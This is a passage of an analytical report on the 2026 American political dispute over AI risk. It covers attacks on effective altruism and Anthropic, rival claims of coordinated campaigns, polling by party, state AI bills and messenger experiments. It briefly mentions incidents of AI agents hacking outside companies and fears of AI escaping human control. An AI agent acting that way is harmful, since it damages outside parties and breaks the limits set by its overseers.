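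The memo's author claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and "possible machine minds over Americans". The author also named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the EA network, and called their ties to it "the Anthropic knot".

| Link in the memo | Support for it | What lies behind it |
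|---|---|---|
| EA and the warnings about AI | Documented, but overstated | EA donors paid for much of the field. Geoffrey Hinton and others give the same warning without needing their money |
| EA and foreigners | Loose | Members tend to count lives equally and give where a dollar saves most |
| EA and shrimp | Loose | Animal welfare is an EA cause, and members have discussed whether shrimp are conscious |
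| EA and future people | Documented for some members | Longtermists give future generations great weight. Other members do not |
| EA and machine minds | Loose | Some people in and around the movement ask whether an AI could deserve moral concern |
| The Amodeis and EA | Ties documented, founding role disputed | Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, once led an EA-linked funder. Both Amodeis deny being members |
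| Amodei and abortion, veganism or rights for "digital minds" | Absent | The memo lists these subjects without directly tying them to him |
| Sam Bankman-Fried and those same subjects | Absent | The memo mentions the convicted fraudster anyway |

Effective altruists typically claim that a foreigner, an animal or a person not yet born counts for something. By using the word "over", the author turns each claim into a ranking in which the reader's family comes second. In the case of foreigners, Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, reports that donors have given $1.4 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, an EA-linked evaluator, which expects the money to save over 340,000 lives. That is about $4,100 a life. Someone who values an American and a Malawian equally will still send the money to Malawi if saving a life costs more in America.

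A reader may reasonably believe that citizens should come first, and therefore disagree with EA about charity. That disagreement has no bearing on whether a company can control the system it is building.

The charge about machine minds also conflicts with the rest of the memo. People who warn that AI might escape human control want humans to keep authority over the machines. A person can hold that view and still wonder whether an AI can suffer, as some at Anthropic do. But the author needed readers to see effective altruists as both terrified of AI and too fond of it. An audience that already dislikes a group may not notice the conflict, because each charge separately confirms that these people are odd.

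Amodei became the target even though Musk, Altman and Hassabis had also called for slowing down. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. The White House and its allies also thought that Anthropic employed too many Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". These reasons had little to do with the quality of Amodei's evidence. Five days later, Trump seated Musk on his left at a lunch for AI executives.

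A reader who believed every claim about Amodei and ignored him would still have to consider the other three executives, Hinton, and the 1,100 AI company employees who had signed a letter in July asking for tools to pace development. These people are not fully independent of one another, but a family connection between Daniela Amodei and an EA funder is not a reason to dismiss them.

### The case against slowing down

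The administration also had arguments, and they would be just as good or bad if nobody had ever heard of EA.

The main argument against slowing AI development is competition with China. On 29 September, Trump said, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued that a pause or excessive regulation could let China get ahead, but in the same interview he accepted the need for transparency and oversight (정, 2026, *트럼프, AI 수장들과 회동⋯'속도조절론' 머리 맞댄다*).

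This argument is about the drawbacks of a precaution. If rivalry with China makes those drawbacks too great, a listener should reject the precaution but still consider the danger as likely as before. Trump called the danger itself a hoax, which is a case of solution aversion if dislike of the precaution led to the disbelief.

The argument works best against an American pause that China would not join. It is weaker against compulsory testing, which takes less time, and against a joint slowdown. Trump turned down a joint slowdown too. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. He may doubt that anyone could verify China's compliance. That is a serious difficulty, but it calls for work on verification rather than arguments about shrimp welfare.

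There is also an economic argument against a slowdown. Forlini describes fears in the administration that one could sink a stock market that AI shares had lifted, and The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) notes the American economy's growing dependence on AI. The cost could be large, but it also gives a president a motive to play down the danger, so anyone who discounts Amodei's view because he owns shares should discount the president's somewhat too.

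Some critics also distrusted the companies. Trump asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own businesses. One possible answer is that they believe their own warnings. Sacks argued that alarm helps the leading companies against open-source rivals. Some Republicans in Congress dismissed the warnings as a money grab and were relaxed about the technology, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Whether these suspicions are justified depends on the rule being proposed. A licence that only rich companies can afford would support Sacks's argument. The independent evaluation that Amodei wanted would burden his own company first, though he might also gain from it if careless competitors had to catch up.

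At the lunch on 29 September, Trump announced that he and the AI companies' leaders had signed a voluntary accord with internal and external reviews of the technology. He praised their "self-policing". This was a partial concession, since such policing would have little purpose if the whole danger were a hoax.

### Who accepted the label and who did not

Anthropic's leaders rejected the EA label. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela Amodei saying of EA in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and the early employee Amanda Askell saying it is "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also insisted that he is not a member. These denials may accurately describe how the three see themselves, but the ties to EA through money, staff and marriage remain, and a suspicious listener will take the denials as a reason to look harder for those ties.

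More than a dozen Republican legislators broke with the president, telling the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risk seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). "It's not a hoax," said Senator Thom Tillis, who advised anyone telling Trump otherwise to look at what Anthropic and others had seen. John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about AI becoming something like an independent species. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", a remark more about votes than about danger. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced systems.

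A dozen or so is a small part of the about 270 Republicans in Congress, and reporters quote the people who are willing to talk. Boudreaux (2026) reported in *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* that others sided with Trump. Johnson defended him by narrowing the claim: "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years, okay? That's a hoax." Hubinger had given odds of more than one in ten, rather than saying that everyone would be dead, and a person can reject certainty of doom and still find those odds alarming. Even so, the dissenters are more believable because contradicting a president of one's own party seven weeks before an election takes some courage. None of them had to defend EA, because they treated the warning and the movement as separate subjects.

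People outside Trump's camp also attacked the movement. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous" and that what they say about AI safety is "bullshit". The donor was anonymous and had a financial interest, so the remark is evidence of little beyond how widely people dislike EA. Futrelle argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (*The Nation*, 2026) that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump complained about. Gyauch-Lewis wrote in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (*The New Republic*, 2026) that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced EA because it justified hoarding wealth.

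The left-wing critics mostly accuse effective altruism of serving the technology industry, while Trump's allies accuse it of stifling the industry. The movement is loosely organized and includes people who fit each description. But a voter who hears both charges may conclude only that everyone agrees something is wrong with effective altruists.

Peter Singer, the philosopher who helped launch the movement, replied in October. He answered the line about shrimp and families fairly well by giving the figures on lives saved. He also contrasted Trump's poor approval ratings with EA's majority support among people familiar with its ideas. That comparison is a poor defence because people who have learned about a movement are more likely than others to approve of it, and because an unpopular president can still be right. It also encourages readers to choose EA as the anti-Trump side, which is roughly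 how the memo's author wanted EA to be seen.

### Two accusations of orchestration

By late September each side was accusing the other of running a coordinated campaign.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the most detailed case against Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He reports that Coxon had belonged to EA circles before joining either company, and concludes that an organised network helped him time and spread his resignation, though he still found Coxon's fear "heartfelt". A researcher who becomes frightened only after joining a company has probably seen something alarming there, but if Goertzel's account is right, Coxon may have arrived frightened and might have left in any case. His resignation would then be weaker evidence about what goes on inside. It would still be good evidence of sincerity, since he reportedly left two months before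 his equity vested.

The claim that a network produced the reaction is much weaker. If EA groups could generate 100 million views, they would presumably have done it for Leike or Sharma. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks Coxon happened to post when a year of AI news had made the public ready to listen. Lichtenberg adds that opposition to data centres had become a majority view that spring, and that a post can spread because it is already spreading. Friends of Coxon may well have shared his post on purpose, but that would explain the first few thousand readers better than the next hundred million.

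The opposite accusation came from Model Republic, a site linked to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts attacking AI safety. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked immediately after the resignation. The most vocal accounts included those of people tied to the White House, the *All-In* podcast, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and industry-linked political groups such as Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action.

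Johnston concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, and that some people who posted heavily had no known tie to the industry. But he argues that the charge of a concerted campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

Johnston's data support part of this. People with a financial or political interest were prominent among the attackers, so a reader should not count each hostile post as an independent judgement. But the data don't show that anyone coordinated the posts. One would expect a spike after the most widely read AI resignation ever, with or without a plan. Johnston also searched for accounts that made these attacks, so he could not learn how common industry ties were among everyone discussing AI that week. One of the nine lines of attack he lists, that existing liability law can replace new regulation, is an ordinary policy argument that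 a person could hold for good reasons.

Sacks's map of "doomer" funding had the same gap in 2025. Shared donors or interests are not enough to prove a campaign. That would take evidence such as payments for posts, common instructions or drafts shared in advance. Even proof of a paid campaign would not change how strong the argument about China is.

In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* came closer to such proof. It reports that a marketing company called Urban Legend had likely paid more than 80 influencers, over more than a year, to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some articles attacked "AI doomers". Others defended selling chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that America must protect its lead, though different clients may have wanted different articles. One post was marked as an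 advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. This is solid evidence that one post was paid for, but payment for most of the others is inferred, and the report does not establish that money drove the September backlash.

### October and November

The campaign did not keep Amodei out of the White House. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. But on 27 September, three days after the memo became public, he had dinner with the president at the White House, and he returned for the lunch on the 29th. He would not discuss the dinner, according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* (2026). Evidently, a politician can vilify the head of a very valuable company in public and still want to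 hear from him.

The campaign did not unite Republicans either. In early October, Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) summarised reporting by Politico that Hawley's populist push against AI was dividing the party. A week later Trump called people who held out against AI "THE ENEMY". Writing in the very conservative magazine *The New American*, Kyrylenko objected that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights (*Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics*, 2026). Forlini had already noticed that public fear of AI seemed to grow during the attacks, though it might have grown faster without them.

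The label remained in use after the September news. On 9 November, eNCA's report still explained EA through the names its enemies had given it, including the Daily Caller's "AI Doomsday Cartel". Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism saw an opportunity in this. "People are curious to learn about us now," he said, pointing to attendance at the movement's New York conference in October. Potential members could be curious about the movement while people who would never join remained hostile to it.

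Later that month the charge against Anthropic changed. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some of the company's staff thought people should eventually hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, defended human control. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will". He also wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning.

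His denial makes his current view clear. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject, and he could not deny on his employees' behalf what some of them think. The critics here had at least moved to a question about AI, that of which decisions machines should make, and it is fair to judge a company by its answer.

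The older style of attack also continued. In the same week, d'Ancona (2026) argued in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, published in a British weekly, that the company makes pious claims about averting an apocalypse while bringing one closer. The *New York Post* had already used "cult" as an insult for people who worry too much about AI, whereas d'Ancona applied it to people he thought did not worry enough.

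## What surveys, legislatures and elections show about AI

Since 2023, opponents of AI regulation have called people who warn about AI "doomers", "decels" and "effective altruists". Polls suggest that these names have not divided the public as deeply as climate politics did. Republicans are now slightly less worried about AI than Democrats, but that gap is recent, and a few years ago Republicans were more worried.

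### A gap that changed direction

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table gives the share who were more concerned, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. Most of the figures up to 2025 come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The 2021 gap between the parties comes from *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (Tech Brew, 2025), and the 2026 figures come from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026).

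| Survey | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 45% | 31% | About 15 (Republicans higher) |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13 (Republicans higher) |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 (Democrats higher) |
| June 2026 | 49% | 56% | 7 (Democrats higher) |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans has never been much above 15 points on AI, whereas on climate it had reached 54 points by 2026. As with climate, most of the change came from Democrats, whose concern about AI rose by 25 points in under five years. Republicans' concern rose and then fell most of the way back.

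Labels might explain the fall in Republican concern about AI between 2023 and 2025, when Republican leaders complained of "woke AI" and Vice President Vance mocked hand-wringing about safety. But concern could also have fallen because people worry less about a technology when their own party is in charge of it, whether or not they have heard of effective altruism. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's later survey report, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), also found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the American government's ability to regulate AI.

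Pew finished interviewing for its 2026 figures on 28 June, more than two months before Trump called fear of AI a hoax, so his posts did not cause the seven-point gap. A reader could easily think they did, because Pew published the figures on 16 September, two days after he made the claim.

### How weak is "weak polarisation"?

In February and March 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), respondents answered "about the same" most often on AI regulation (24%), which also divided the parties least. Even there, 73% of Democrats thought Harris would have done better, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap is large, though smaller than the gaps of 75 or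 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

The question mostly measures how people feel about Harris and Trump. When the same researchers left politicians out, Democrats' and Republicans' answers were much closer. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in the second round of the survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the country over the next ten years. More Democrats (80%) than Republicans (58%) thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

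In the second round, in June and July, 93% of the people from the first round took part again, so changes between the rounds reflect people changing their minds more than a change in who answered. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Opposition grew at least as much among Republicans as among Democrats, even though the administration was promoting AI infrastructure.

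### The reputation of companies

The Washington Times (2026) describes the Axios Harris poll, an annual ranking of company reputations. In 2024, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the difference was 12 points, and Nvidia, Meta and X had also become relatively more popular on the right. In the poll, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year. The newspaper's opening claim that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies therefore goes too far.

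Anthropic, the company that critics most often tie to effective altruism, had a gap of only one point and ranked 15th of 100 companies, against 68th for OpenAI. Earlier in the year, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The small gap could mean that neither the order nor the label had reached the public. But it also puts Anthropic at least 11 points to the left of OpenAI, and if the other AI companies had drifted to the right, hostility from the White House might explain the difference. Anthropic was new to the ranking in 2026, so there is no earlier score to compare.

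### One poll, worked through

A poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, at the height of the campaign against effective altruism, shows that voters of the two parties can agree about AI while disagreeing about the president. Its one-page results sheet, *Trump and AI* (2026), doesn't name the pollster or the funder, so readers can't take the source into account when judging the results. The layout doesn't identify the source either, because at least three groups have published polls in almost the same format: the AI Policy Institute (*AI Toplines*, 2026), the Future of Life Institute (*AI Principles*, 2026) and Demand Progress (*National AI Toplines*, 2025).

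The main results were:

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety first "when it comes to AI" | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Put innovation first | 10% | 18% | 8 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Disapprove of it | 86% | 18% | 68 |
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | 4% | 77% | 73 |

The seven-point gap on safety could well be due to chance. If about 370 respondents came from each party, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly eight points. The gaps on Trump are far too large to be due to chance.

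Among Republicans, 73% put safety first and 40% approved of Trump's AI policy, so at least 33% put safety first without approving of his policy. At least 13% did both, since the two shares add up to 113%. Few Republicans had turned against the president over AI, however. Nearly all of the gap between his 77% job approval and his 40% approval on AI policy came from Republicans who were unsure about his AI policy, who made up 42% of the group. A party cue might still sway voters who haven't made up their minds about a leader's position.

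These figures are limited evidence about the effect of labels. The question on priorities asked voters to choose between two attractive words, and "safety" can mean protection from insults, job losses or extinction. The question mentioned no drawbacks and named no person or group. Respondents who chose safety might have answered differently if the question had described it as the priority of effective altruists.

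The sheet also lists only "web panels" as the source of the pollster's respondents, which usually means people who signed themselves up. Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be unreliable. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% agreed when Pew put the same question to people it had recruited at random. The figures on AI are probably not that far off, because they resemble those from better surveys. Annenberg's panel, recruited by random methods, also showed a small partisan gap on the danger and a larger one on regulation.

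### What the autumn polls asked

Pollsters asked about AI often in September and October 2026, and much of the difference between their results comes from how they worded their questions.

Large majorities expressed some worry about the danger itself. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned when asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The combined 73% can include people who think the threat is very unlikely, because the question says "could potentially" and someone who puts the chance at 1% can honestly say they are somewhat concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people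 more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Most people also wanted developers to go more slowly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing "too fast". When Quinnipiac offered people four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that the public would slow development but not stop it.

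The agreement weakened when pollsters mentioned rival countries. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In Politico's poll, people split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead over China. Both polls may describe the same slowdown, but Politico's wording brings in national rivals and repeats one party's main argument. People disagreed here about the remedy, and many who wanted to keep the lead over China presumably still thought the danger was real.

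In a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters thought both the administration and Congress took AI's risks too lightly and wanted new regulations. The poll came three weeks after the president's talk of a hoax, which suggests that he had not persuaded the country.

### Why before and after is not enough

Comparing polls from August and October would not isolate the effect of the September campaign, because the campaign was a response to events that could themselves have changed people's minds. Those events included Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies, and four chief executives' calls for a slower pace.

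Suppose 60% of Republicans worried about AI in August, and the news alone would have raised this to 66%, but the president's posts lowered it by six points. A pollster would record 60% both in August and afterward, and might report that the campaign had no effect.

Researchers sometimes get around this by using a comparison group. Suppose 60% of Democrats had also been worried in August and 68% were in October. If that rise shows how the news affected everyone, the campaign must have lowered worry among Republicans by eight points. But Democrats read Trump's posts too. If the posts annoyed 2% of them into worrying more, the news caused only six points of the rise, and the campaign lowered worry among Republicans by six points. The method needs a comparison group that the campaign did not affect, and no such group exists in a national argument.

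Comparing different pollsters adds to the difficulty. On 15 September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. The two pollsters more likely reached different people and asked them different questions than captured a backlash against Trump's posts. In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) gave Democrats only a small lead, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. On this evidence, neither party yet had an established advantage on AI.

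Trump's ratings on AI were slipping before he first mentioned a hoax. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), released on the day of his posts, found that 57% of respondents thought he had handled AI poorly, up seven points since March, and 23% thought he had handled it well. In November, a Reuters/Ipsos survey of registered voters found that 56% disapproved of his handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two surveys are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign that the campaign much changed his standing on AI.

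Annenberg's panel is the best starting point for a better study. If the researchers interview the same people again, they can see who changed their minds after September, and whether those who had heard the label "effective altruist" changed more. They still could not be sure that the label was the reason, because people who follow politics closely enough to know it differ in other ways from those who don't.

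### Did anti-AI sentiment grow?

Fortune reported in 2026 that anti-AI sentiment had grown, but Quinnipiac's polls seem to contradict this. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in late September 53% did. The share expecting more good was 34% both times. Quinnipiac accurately described the result as "little changed".

Other evidence is mixed. In Annenberg's survey, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39% between early spring and summer, a change well within the margin of error. Navigator Research found that favourable views of AI rose from 42% in September to 46% in October, while unfavourable views fell from 51% to 45%. But opposition to data centres rose from 49% in Annenberg's first round to 61% in its second. Fortune is clearly right over a longer period, as the share of people Pew found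 to be more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026.

So hostility to particular projects grew during 2026, while general expectations of harm hardly moved. The phrase "anti-AI sentiment" covers both. Quinnipiac's question about daily life could also have missed a change in the fears that Coxon's post was about, since a person may find a chatbot useful at work and still fear what its successors will do. Quinnipiac's question about human survival comes closer to that fear, but there is no earlier reading to compare with the 73%, so it can't show a trend.

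### How legislators came to divide

Politicians had to deal with AI before most voters had an opinion on it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied American state legislatures from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT had much influence and before "doomer" was a common insult. Their study is therefore a fair guide to how AI divides politicians without today's labels.

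A survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators drew answers from 129, in 44 states. Of these, 65% wanted to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The parties differed more on what to do. Formal government regulation had the support of 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31 points less supportive of building up the government's own expertise in AI. The gap also varied with how AI was used. While 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, the figures for self-driving cars were 28% and 31%.

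The response rate was under 2%, and legislators who answer an email about AI probably care more about it than their colleagues do. The researchers therefore also studied the testimony, debates and votes in four cases of AI regulation that passed. They identify four things that can divide the parties: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which policy area the bill belongs to.

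| Bill | Main problem in the debate | Tool | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Secrecy | Public access to how the software works | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI review of job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, amendment to the same law | Racial bias | Reporting applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
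| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Racial and other discrimination | Self-testing and self-reporting | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, bias among them | Pause on new purchases by police and schools | Republicans split |

The strictness of the bills can't fully explain how Republicans voted. Colorado's insurance bill called for companies to test themselves and provided no enforcement, yet every Republican who voted opposed it. The next year, some of the same Republicans supported a much stricter measure, a pause on facial recognition. The witnesses were different. Insurers and chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill, civil-rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. On facial recognition, six academics supported the restrictions, and the only opponents were a trade association and Clearview AI, which sells the technology. Perhaps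 Republicans listened to the academics, or perhaps they had fewer business allies to defend. The policy area also changed, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

A factional label would work mainly through the third trigger, who takes part. Opponents of California's SB 1047 pointed to a sponsor's ties to effective altruism to change how legislators saw the whole bill. But the earlier cases show that AI bills could split along party lines over race and the size of government, even when nobody mentioned the movement. A partisan vote on AI in 2026 is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a label caused the split.

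### Shopping for a policy area

One way around these divisions is what Jacobson and colleagues call *subsystem shopping*, in which a bill's supporters choose the policy subsystem where it will meet least resistance. A policy subsystem is the set of people, institutions and familiar arguments that surround one area of policy, such as criminal justice or education. Supporters of AI bills often have a choice because AI touches many areas and doesn't belong to any one of them.

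Idaho's HB 118 dealt with software that some courts use to score the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, wanted these tools open to public inspection. His first draft also required proof that they were free of bias, which drew the bill into an old dispute about race and criminal justice. One colleague denied that the bias existed. A representative of Idaho's defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" and said that the existing bail system was the real injustice. The committee only narrowly advanced the bill.

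Chaney and his allies then argued instead that nobody should be judged by a "black box", whatever one thought about race. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and this interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The debate was now about what governments may do to citizens with secret software, which worries both conservatives and liberals. Chaney removed the requirement to prove the tools unbiased, and the legislature passed the rest of the bill unanimously.

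The director of the American Bail Coalition, a lobby for companies that insure bail bonds, helped him draft the bill. These companies lose business when a risk score leads a judge to release someone without bail. The director's financial interest is a reason to check his claims about the software, and the bill allowed people to do that.

The unanimous agreement depended on dropping the provision that would have tested for discrimination. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that such agreement is often a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party accepts a weak rule as a first step and the other accepts it to prevent a stronger one. Roughly this happened in Illinois, where a bipartisan law on job interviews led within two years to a more divided vote. Their cases include only bills that became law, so they can't say how often the same approach failed. Agreement of this kind should also get harder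 to reach over time, as companies learn to lobby and voters learn which position their party expects them to take.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These issues are more immediate to voters than extinction, and a candidate can raise them without any connection to the people Trump's allies were attacking. They also matched what voters already believed. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

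Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. These results don't show that the public rejected the campaign against effective altruism. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) already had Democrats ahead by 51% to 39% in late September, and voters also had the economy and foreign conflicts to consider.

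The groups' records are also weak evidence. A group that backs ten candidates, each with an 80% chance of winning, should expect eight victories even if its spending has no effect. Any group that favoured Democrats would also have done well in such a year. To learn whether the label lost candidates votes, a researcher would need to compare candidates who held the same position on AI and ran in similar districts, only some of whom had been called doomers or effective altruists by their opponents. That comparison would still be imperfect, because campaigns may well choose to attack candidates who are already struggling.

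Another result from the same Quinnipiac poll is better evidence about the parties. It showed that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. If the same voters answered both questions, Democratic supporters and the 10% who backed neither party could account for at most 61% of voters, so at least 10% were Republican supporters who preferred such candidates. That is at least a quarter of Republican supporters, and the true share was probably much higher. They could want guardrails and still vote for a party whose president had said that he was the only guardrail AI needed.

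Transformer concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas in the new Congress. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

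## Trials of different messengers and wording

Polls in 2026 found that many Republicans were worried about AI even while their president was calling the worry a hoax. Warnings aimed at Republicans who aren't worried can change the speaker, the wording, or both. Researchers have tried each approach, mostly with vaccines and climate change and only recently with AI.

An *unexpected messenger* is someone who gives a warning that the audience would not expect from their side. The surprise should make the warning stronger evidence.

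### Four invented experts

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and can cause cervical cancer. After American regulators approved a vaccine in 2006, states argued over whether to require it for schoolgirls, and the argument soon followed political lines. *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) tested how far people's views of the vaccine depended on who was speaking.

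In 2007 the researchers asked 1,538 American adults about the vaccine's risks and benefits. One group read no arguments, and another read one argument for compulsory vaccination and one against. The largest group, of 1,032 people, read the same two arguments, each attributed to one of four invented experts. All four were white men, and each was shown with a photograph and a list of his books. One seemed conservative, with books titled *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, while another had written *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*.

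The table compares readers who are hierarchical individualists, who favour traditional social roles and dislike government interference, with egalitarian communitarians, who favour equality and shared responsibility. The scores, on a scale from 1 to 4, measure how far each group thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
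|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without a named source | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each argument from the expected expert | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| The experts on unexpected sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Two experts equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

When the experts took the sides readers expected, the gap was five times as large as among people who read no arguments. When they took unexpected sides, it shrank back to 0.16. Hierarchical individualists became less worried by 0.34 points and egalitarian communitarians became more worried by 0.33, so average worry hardly changed. A health department using this approach to persuade parents to accept the vaccine would gain some conservatives and lose some liberals.

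The scores are estimates from a statistical model in which people's values and their closeness to the experts explained only 7% of the variation in answers. The speaker's identity can therefore clearly change the gap between groups and still be a poor predictor of what any one person will think.

In real debates, nobody can make both sides send unexpected advocates. *Cultural advocacy of HPV vaccine* (2007) describes a more realistic case, in which one advocate "vouches" for an unexpected position while debating someone who shares his values. An audience then learns that people like them disagree. In this kind of debate, shown in the last row of the table, the gap is 0.33 points smaller than with the expected experts.

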